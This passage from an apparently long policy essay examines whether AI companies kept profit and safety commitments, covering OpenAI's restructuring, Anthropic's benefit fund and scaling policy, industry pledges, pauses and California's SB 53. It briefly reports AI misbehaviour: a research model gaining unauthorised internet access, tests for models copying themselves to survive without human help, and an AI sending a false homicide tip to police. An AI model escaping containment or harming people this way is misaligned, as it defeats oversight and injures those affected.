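At $500 billion, the size of the caps determines which arrangement is better for the nonprofit. At $5 trillion, the capped arrangement would have given it more than three times as much under either assumption about the caps. The cap worked like the top band of a Windfall Clause with a rate of 100%, and the restructuring replaced it with a flat share. OpenAI therefore made the nonprofit's position more secure if the company has ordinary success, but reduced the public's claim if that success is extraordinary.

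The reported 20% yearly increase makes the loss smaller. If it applied to every investor, capped claims of $250 billion would grow to about $3.9 trillion in 15 years. The nonprofit's share of a $5 trillion company would then be $1.1 trillion, slightly less than the value of its 26% stake.

OpenAI's argument about capital depends on how much removing the cap increased the company's value. With capped claims of $250 billion, the nonprofit would have received $1.3 trillion from a company worth $1.55 trillion, the same as it gets from 26% of a company worth $5 trillion. So the nonprofit lost nothing if removing the cap made OpenAI at least 3.2 times as valuable as it would otherwise have become. That is possible, since an AI company short of computing power can fall behind quickly, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have been worth with the cap.

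### The attorneys general

OpenAI could not make the change alone. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop it. They had a large effect on who controls the company. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit as a shareholder without control, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after discussions with both offices.

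When they agreed not to oppose the restructuring in October 2025, the attorneys general obtained several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own criteria for release.
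- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must be people who do not sit on the company's board.
- The company must warn the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

The condition about separate directors addressed the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, almost everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people would have represented both sides in any dispute over the foundation's rights. Two separate directors can object, but the others can still outvote them.

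None of these conditions restored the cap. The two elected attorneys general negotiated over an asset that might one day have been worth trillions of dollars to people around the world, most of whom live outside their states. They also have to keep defending the terms they obtained. A critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask them to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

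### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, tried to enforce its original promise in court. He left OpenAI's board in 2018, started a competing AI company in 2023 and sued in federal court in August 2024. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business for private gain. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Musk asked the court to undo the reorganisation and remove both men. He also asked it to make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion.

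On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limit for suing was three years, according to Fortune. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

The dispute over timing was partly about the cap on profits. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the cap. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI replied that Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. The judge thought the question close enough to leave to a jury and twice refused to decide it herself before the trial.

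Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a binding promise. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also did not need to consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved too badly to deserve a remedy because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. The case therefore sets no precedent that a company may drop a founding promise whenever it likes, but it does show how a company can escape one by moving away from it gradually. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, took much larger investments in the years that followed, and removed the cap in 2025. A donor who had sued in 2019 would have struggled to show any loss, because the excess profits were still hypothetical. The period for suing over the first step had run out by the time the sums were enormous.

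Attorneys general have more time to sue; California's has ten years to bring a case over a breach of charitable trust. They can also act before a change takes effect, as they did with OpenAI, and can sue without having donated anything. But they can choose not to sue, and they are unlikely to challenge a restructuring they have approved. Most people have no way to enforce a promise made to humanity in general, and even a rich and determined co-founder could not enforce it.

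### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has never capped its investors' returns. It announced on 18 October 2026 that it was committing 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval, with more to follow if the company kept growing. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggested that the fund might make large donations to charities or pay money directly to groups of people, such as workers harmed by AI.

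Eight days later Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. *Five Percent, If* (2026), by Token Runner, a website built with Anthropic's own model, closely compares the two texts. It found that the company now described the shares as already contributed and did not mention a stockholder vote. The contribution was 846,840,960 shares, or 5% of the total at the end of June, counting shares that employees and lenders had a right to receive.

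These shares were worth $70 billion at $83 each, the price Anthropic set for its flotation on 18 November. The gift was expensive because it came so late. An obligation that costs $70 billion on the day a company accepts it gives outsiders much stronger evidence of the company's intentions than a pledge with an expected cost of $1 billion, as long as the company has actually parted with the money.

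Anthropic has not yet given away the shares in the fund. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and in the October filing Anthropic's board kept the power to decide on all payments until it approved a governance structure. The board could give the shares to someone else or sell them. For accounting purposes, the shares do not count as outstanding while the subsidiary holds them. They are earmarked for charity and, importantly, Anthropic has disclosed the arrangement to investors and regulators in a legal filing.

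Who owns the shares matters most if Anthropic gets into trouble. Its board could take shares back from a wholly owned fund to fend off a takeover or raise cash, but not from an independent charity. No charity or worker has a right to the shares, so none could sue if the board changed its mind.

Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. That is reasonable, because nobody knows yet whether AI will cause mass unemployment, and a conventional charity might find it hard to send money to millions of people regardless of their need. But an independent trustee could be just as free to choose among causes, and the company would not be able to keep the money. Anthropic promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the following months, so it may still create such a trustee. It has also promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political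 donations.

Because Anthropic announced the fund before the flotation, people who bought shares in November knew that 5% was set aside for the public and that the board might add more, and they could account for this in the price they paid. If Anthropic had waited a year, the new shareholders could have complained that it was giving away their property.

### Up to 15% or up to 33%

According to Anthropic's announcement, the board may choose to add another 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". This can be read in two ways. If each increase is measured from the previous threshold, the thresholds are 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times the baseline, and so on. If each is measured from the baseline, they are 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline, and so on. The difference between the two readings is small at first but becomes large as the company's value grows.

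| Value relative to the baseline | Fund's maximum if each step builds on the last | Fund's maximum if steps are measured from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 7% | 9% |
| 4 times | 11% | 17% |
| 8 times | 15% | 33% |

An eightfold rise counts as five steps on one reading, which gives 15%, and fourteen on the other, which gives 33%. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at the flotation price, based on the June share count. If that value rose eightfold, the difference between 15% and 33% of it would be about $2 trillion.

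The registration statement confirmed the smaller number. According to the passages that Token Runner quotes, each step requires the share price to rise 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the flotation price. The first milestone is therefore $124.50 and the fifth about $630. The price must also have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, which prevents a brief surge from triggering a contribution. Each contribution consists of new shares, which slightly dilute the fund's existing stake, so five full steps would bring the fund to about 14%, not 15%.

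The fund's original 5% is not protected from dilution either. Anthropic issued about 1.4 billion new shares in its flotation and an accompanying private sale to business partners, which alone reduced the fund's stake to roughly 4.6%.

Because the steps in Anthropic's schedule are tied to the share price, they cover a company that spends everything it earns, which the Windfall Clause does not. The schedule would also be less burdensome than the clause's higher bands. At the first milestone, the company would have gained about $700 billion in value, and the extra 2% would be worth about $42 billion. At the fifth, 2% would be worth more than $200 billion.

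But the board "may, in its discretion," issue up to 2% at each step, so it could issue nothing without breaking a promise. By the checklist for credible commitments, the schedule has a precise trigger but an optional amount, which makes it more a published intention than an obligation. The pressure on Anthropic to follow it is mainly reputational, because the company has told the public exactly when to expect a decision, and journalists can ask about it then.

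Anthropic defends the schedule by saying that other technology companies use similar ones to reward their executives, while it is directing the shares to the public. But an executive with such a pay package usually has a contract and can sue for the shares after reaching the milestone.

### Who controls Anthropic's board

The board controls the fund, and four of its seven directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to keep the company to its public purpose. Anthropic described the trustees as independent and "financially disinterested" in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before it set the share price. Their special class of shares entitles them to elect and remove directors but not to receive any profits.

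Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the trust has places for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's investors therefore cannot appoint trustees directly. But one of the four directors needs an additional approval, and the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trustees could refuse to re-elect directors who left the fund unused, but could not order a payment themselves.

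Anthropic was slow to give the trust its full power but did so within the period it had announced. Business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that the company had promised the trust a majority of the board by September 2027. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become the majority, after the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Handing over control of the board when the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars is a bigger concession than promising to do so when it is small.

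The founders hold the other main source of power, a single jointly held share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Public investors and other ordinary shareholders have the other 49.9%. Selling more shares to the public does not reduce the founders' majority. If most of the founders still at the company cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes generally follow the ordinary shareholders' vote.

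Other people can also change the trust. Before the IPO, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end it, a power *Fortune* called a "kill switch". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the new rules that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This removes the danger that outside investors would abolish it to increase profits. The decision now belongs to people who know the company well, though many of them own a lot of its stock.

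The founders' own pledges reduce that conflict of interest. A founder who really intends to give away 80% of a fortune keeps only 20 cents of each extra dollar, so has less reason to weaken the trust for money. Founders might still want to weaken it for other reasons, such as a disagreement about strategy. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to be better at ensuring ordinary good governance than at protecting AI safety.

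Delaware law offers a weak outside check. Only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Before Anthropic went public, a 2% stake would have cost about $28 billion, so the listing made it far easier to qualify to sue. But courts defer to any balance that informed and disinterested directors could reasonably choose, which protects the board from shareholders whether it gives away $40 billion or nothing.

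Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly criticized the public benefit corporation structure as a whole for letting the company decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when that benefit "becomes costly". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, still saw value in the structure. He argued that Twitter's directors had little choice but to sell when Musk offered far more than its advisers thought the company was worth, even if they thought he was a bad owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation, he said, could have weighed that concern and refused.

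### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though some accounts say 80% of their wealth. Caproasia's *United States AI Research Startup Anthropic 7 Co-Founders Fortune Increased* put their combined fortune at $112 billion earlier in 2026, so the pledges were worth about $90 billion, more than the company's fund. Anthropic also matches shares its employees pledge to charity, and about half of employees take part. The company estimates that these promises cover roughly 20% of its shares in total, including the fund's 5%.

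Anthropic's founders are the best example at either company of people promising money before they had it. In 2021 their shares might easily have become worthless, and the 80% they had pledged had a small expected value. Anthropic has not published a contract that names a recipient or a deadline, so it is unclear whether the pledges still bind the founders. If they have not promised the money to a particular charity, no charity can sue for it. More is known about the company's matching programme, which cost $541 million in 2025, about 4% of operating expenses.

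The special voting share held by Anthropic's founders makes their pledges easier to keep. Many entrepreneurs keep their stock because they would lose control of the company by giving it away, but Anthropic's founders can donate nearly all their ordinary shares and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. More than 250 of the world's richest people and couples have signed it, promising to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. It is a moral commitment with no legal force. In a review of the pledge's first 15 years, the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American research group, found that only 8 of the 22 American signatories who had died had given away half their fortunes. Laura and John Arnold were the only living original signatories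 who had done so.

Signatories who have died can no longer give more, although some of their estates may still be distributing money. The pledge sets no deadline before death, so living signatories have not broken it. Many of them have given away billions of dollars, but their investments grew faster than their donations. The original signatories who were still billionaires in 2025 had almost four times as much combined wealth as in 2010, before adjusting for inflation.

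The same could happen to Anthropic's founders. If a fortune of $16 billion grows by 15% a year, its owner has to give away $2.4 billion a year to stop it from growing. A pledge of 80% that the founders can fulfil at any time before they die might leave most of the money in their hands for 40 years, but the workers the fund is meant to help may need it within ten. A schedule, such as 5% of the original shares each year, would let outsiders check long before then whether the founders were keeping their pledge.

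### OpenAI's proposal for a Public Wealth Fund

In April 2026, six months after removing its cap, OpenAI proposed a US Public Wealth Fund in a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that benefit from AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. The paper left it to governments and AI companies to work out where the initial money would come from. OpenAI did not commit a percentage of its own shares or profits.

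A public fund could solve the ownership problem with Anthropic's fund, because the company would no longer hold the shares, but the public fund's payments would still depend on politicians. Alaska has run such a fund since 1976, when voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into it. Since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature could decide how much to pay. The savings were protected by the constitution, which can be changed only by a public vote, but the dividends were promised only by an ordinary law.

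OpenAI's proposal would also cover only one country, whereas the nonprofit's claim under the old cap was meant to benefit all of humanity, as are the foundation's shares. A translator in Kenya or a call-centre worker in the Philippines who lost a job to an American company's model would get nothing from a national fund. They would receive a share only if their own governments could buy into the same companies or tax them.

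## Safety promises made before harm, and whether they were kept

Safety pledges are harder to check than pledges to pay money, which anyone can verify. Since 2023 AI companies have pledged to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and hold them back if they prove too dangerous. Like profit pledges, these suffer from time inconsistency, because stopping is easy to promise while no model is dangerous but harder to do once a rival is close behind.

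### How a conditional safety policy works

In a conditional safety policy, a company names a dangerous ability before any of its models has it and states what it will do if one does. For example, the company might promise to withhold a model that can substantially help someone make a biological weapon until expert testers can no longer get that help from it. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the policy.

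Anthropic published the first such policy from a leading developer, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In that version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half the tasks in a test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

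Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to have security that criminals would be unlikely to defeat and governments could defeat only at significant expense. Before releasing one, it had to test the model thoroughly and find no risk of catastrophe. It promised to pause if it became able to build stronger models before these precautions were in place. Anthropic called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

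Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, rather than writing rules for every future level at the start. This gave the company some time to learn more before deciding, but did not let it put off the decision forever. However, Anthropic left enforcement to itself, since it would run the tests, interpret the results and decide when to revise the policy.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

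Anthropic publishes each version of the policy with a log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The table lists the main changes up to version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December.

| Date | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments at least every six months instead of every three | Relaxed | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
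| October 2024 | Early signs of self-copying lead to more tests, not automatically to level 3 precautions | Relaxed | Abilities at that level do not need those precautions |
| October 2024 | New threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research | Strengthened | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop any sophisticated insider | Relaxed | None in the log, which calls the revision minor |
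| February 2026 | General promise to pause removed | Relaxed | A company that paused alone could leave less careful rivals in front |
| February 2026 | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Strengthened | More transparency and accountability |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Strengthened | None in the log |
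| By July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Relaxed | None in the policy |

In October 2024, Anthropic also admitted to several lapses in the policy's first year, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. These were minor, and outsiders would probably never have learned of them if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

The May 2025 change is more troubling because of its timing. Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

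That promise ended in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from stricter industry-wide recommendations, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic had already considered competition in 2023, when it wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify its own being dangerous. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen it substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall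 risk and urge the US government to regulate.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whether the company must delay depends largely on its competitors' progress and safeguards. It must delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that passes the AI research threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay lasts until it can make a strong case for safety. It must also delay if all close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither duty applies if a close competitor lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

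The company argues that a careful developer that stops alone loses its influence over the industry and its ability to do safety research. Whether this justifies continuing depends on how much risk the developer itself adds. Suppose four companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If one stops, it removes its own point, so stopping makes the world less safe only if it leads the other three to add more than one further point between them. That is possible if they all rely on its research, but the company making the judgement has a strong commercial interest in believing it.

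### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The revised policy faced an important test within nine months. One of its thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI itself improves. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic disclosed on 10 November, in a filing for its flotation, that it had met this threshold. It based that conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement.

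METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen Anthropic's private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline rate. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

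A numerical threshold therefore left plenty of room for judgement. Outsiders other than METR could not check the result. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic is committed to ambitious security research, extensive logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and reports on all of these, but not automatically to a pause. Under the 2025 version, a model that dramatically accelerated AI development would have required safeguards, and Anthropic had promised to hold models back until they were in place. The February revision thus removed a duty that might have become burdensome before the end of the year.

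### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its own conditional policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if its risk was high or lower. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025.

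| Change in April 2025 | Effect | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion no longer among the tracked dangers | Relaxed | Usage rules and investigations of misuse suit it better |
| Only "high" and "critical" levels remain | Mostly a simplification | These are the levels that call for action |
| Reports on safeguards as well as on dangerous abilities | Strengthened | Clearer evidence for release decisions |
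| OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Relaxed | The danger from AI as a whole would have changed |

Removing persuasion mattered because OpenAI had already rated its o1 model as medium in that area, the highest level at which it could release a model. The new framework also generally no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for particular uses. OpenAI had left this change off its list, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out.

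Critics of OpenAI's clause about rivals sometimes overlook some of its conditions. The company must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would make it harder for OpenAI to back away from its commitments quietly, but the company itself decides whether it has met them.

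### Two promises with checkable terms

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

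OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power but never published figures that would show whether it kept the promise. The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not what it acquired later. By OpenAI's own account, its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been only about 2% of the 2025 total. OpenAI could have kept its promise with a shrinking share of its computing power, which makes its reported failure to do so harder to excuse.

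After employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google promised in June 2018 not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both promises in February 2025. It now promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law instead. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

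People could dispute what counted as a weapon's "principal purpose" under Google's original pledge, but building a missile guidance system would clearly have broken it. Outsiders have no similarly clear way to tell whether Google has broken its newer promise of appropriate oversight. Google changed its policy openly, and nobody outside the company had a contractual right to object.

### Broken promises or sensible updating

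Companies have a serious defence for revising their safety policies. Nobody in 2023 could have written good safety rules for the models of 2026, and Anthropic said from the start that it would update its policy. A company that kept running a useless test just to look consistent would waste effort it could put into better tests.

Critics answer that Anthropic presented its promise to pause as unconditional and could have written in a broad exception for competition. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI lab's safety commitments are worth anything.

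The best way to judge a revised promise is by what the company learned between making it and changing it. Anthropic learned that early signs of self-copying were less dangerous than it had feared, so relaxing that threshold was sensible. But it already knew about competition in 2023, when it refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. It had since learned that governments were slow to impose common rules. That was a real change in circumstances, but a promise to pause is most valuable when no law requires a pause.

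The timing also counts against the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached an earlier AI research threshold, and two weeks later it replaced the policy. Anthropic had been considering the rewrite for much longer, so the two events may be unrelated, but it is easier to trust a company that loosens its policy when none of its models is near a threshold. Companies could avoid some of this suspicion by waiting a year before any loosened rule takes effect, while still applying stricter rules immediately.

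Anthropic also replaced some hard promises with published goals, and it has met several of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build an internal system that could match all the participants in its public bounty programme at finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards. It finished the system in October 2026, almost three months before its target date. Meeting a modest goal can do more good than making an ambitious promise and later withdrawing it, but this goal did not require Anthropic to give up a model or fall behind a rival.

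### Scores for the White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing, protecting their models from theft and researching the risks to society. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It broke each commitment into specific criteria and gave credit only for publicly disclosed conduct.

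OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. The average for this commitment was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero and the other five averaging about 54%.

The method measures disclosure better than safety. A company with excellent security could score zero because it keeps the details secret, while another could earn credit by describing a weak programme. The low scores still matter, because voluntary promises depend on public pressure and the public cannot respond to conduct it doesn't know about.

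Under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. METR counted 12 companies with published policies by March 2025. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had released theirs in the days before the summit, which suggests that the deadline prompted them to publish.

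Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft of its safety framework by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date too and released one in August 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, though most measures for managing AI risks were still voluntary.

Following a framework is also much harder than publishing one. In August 2025, *TIME* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without detailed safety information. Google had published a short report about three weeks after the release and a fuller one later, and said it was honouring its commitments. The dispute was hard to resolve because the signatories had promised transparency without setting a deadline for each model's report.

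### What led companies to pause in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most valuable work in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

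An incident clearly prompted the September pause. OpenAI does not seem to have been keeping an earlier if-then promise, because the Preparedness Framework's main triggers were dangerous abilities and the incident was a failure to contain a model. The August pause is harder to classify, but OpenAI announced it along with plans to rewrite its safety rules, which suggests it found the existing rules inadequate. Having a safety policy may still have helped by providing staff and procedures for deciding when to stop.

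The September incident led to lasting changes. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe, and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. This is accountability after the fact, but the incident was minor enough for the company to learn from it.

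That November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By its own account, the delay did not follow an incident. The company announced it 20 days after disclosing that it had met its research threshold. Its policy at the time did not clearly require a delay, and nine months earlier it had given up its general promise to pause. A substantial pause therefore did not require a binding promise, though concerns that Anthropic had written into its policy probably influenced the decision.

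Reputation may have mattered too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that, in the weeks before the announcement, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters and a coalition declared that it was not a safe AI laboratory. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news. Investors did not punish the company's caution, but the rise is only weak evidence that they rewarded it, because they were also hearing rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

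Reputation can also work through hiring, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in adopting the same practices.

But Anthropic limits what it will do alone. Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

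### California's SB 53 and the Paris Call

California has turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most of its requirements to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

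A developer has 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

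| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 20 companies that chose to sign | All large frontier developers subject to California law | Ten companies and six countries that chose to sign |
| Deadlines | Frameworks by February 2025 | Fixed dates for reporting incidents and explaining changes | None |
| Limits on risk | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own | No common limits |
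| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable only while that framework is in force. The company can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also reduce its legal exposure by making vague promises. A duty to "strongly consider" a pause, for example, would be almost impossible to break. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so breaching its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate the law.

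In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, such an argument would have affected only the company's reputation, but now a court might have to decide what the promise meant.

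The penalty is small for the companies the law covers. A business with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. SB 53 is therefore likely to influence companies mainly by producing information that journalists, investors and people injured by AI could use against a company that ignored its own rules.

Federal oversight is less settled. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a voluntary system that President Trump has endorsed. But after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, the White House said that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional". As with OpenAI's September pause, an incident led to a firmer response than the earlier promises had.

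Six countries and ten companies returned to the voluntary approach on 9 November 2026, when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call reaches beyond California, and its signatories include governments, which could later turn its terms into law. But a broken promise on testing would be harder to prove than it was when xAI missed its own deadline in 2025, because a company that has arranged no outside testing by 2028 could say that testing had not yet been appropriate.

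## Bonds, compulsory insurance and other ways to combine early duties with later liability

The Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate", which lets each company decide later what testing it must do. In other dangerous industries, governments have often set part of a company's obligation in advance, such as a minimum safety standard or a sum of money the company must secure, and left courts to settle the rest after an accident. In the United States, coal companies post bonds before they mine, and nuclear operators buy insurance before they run a reactor.

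### A minimum safety rule alongside liability

Shavell argued for combining regulation with liability because some companies are never sued by their victims and others cannot pay. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued that the two should also be combined because a company does not know how much care a court will consider reasonable. This reason applies even to a rich company that victims always sue.

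Under a negligence rule, extra care saves a company money in two ways. It prevents some accidents the company would have had to pay for, and it makes a court more likely to clear the company if an accident happens anyway. If the company knows almost exactly how much care a court will require, a little extra care nearly guarantees that it will be cleared, so it takes more care than is worthwhile. If it has little idea what a court will require, a little extra care barely improves its chances, and it may escape liability for accidents it could have prevented, so it tends to take too little care.

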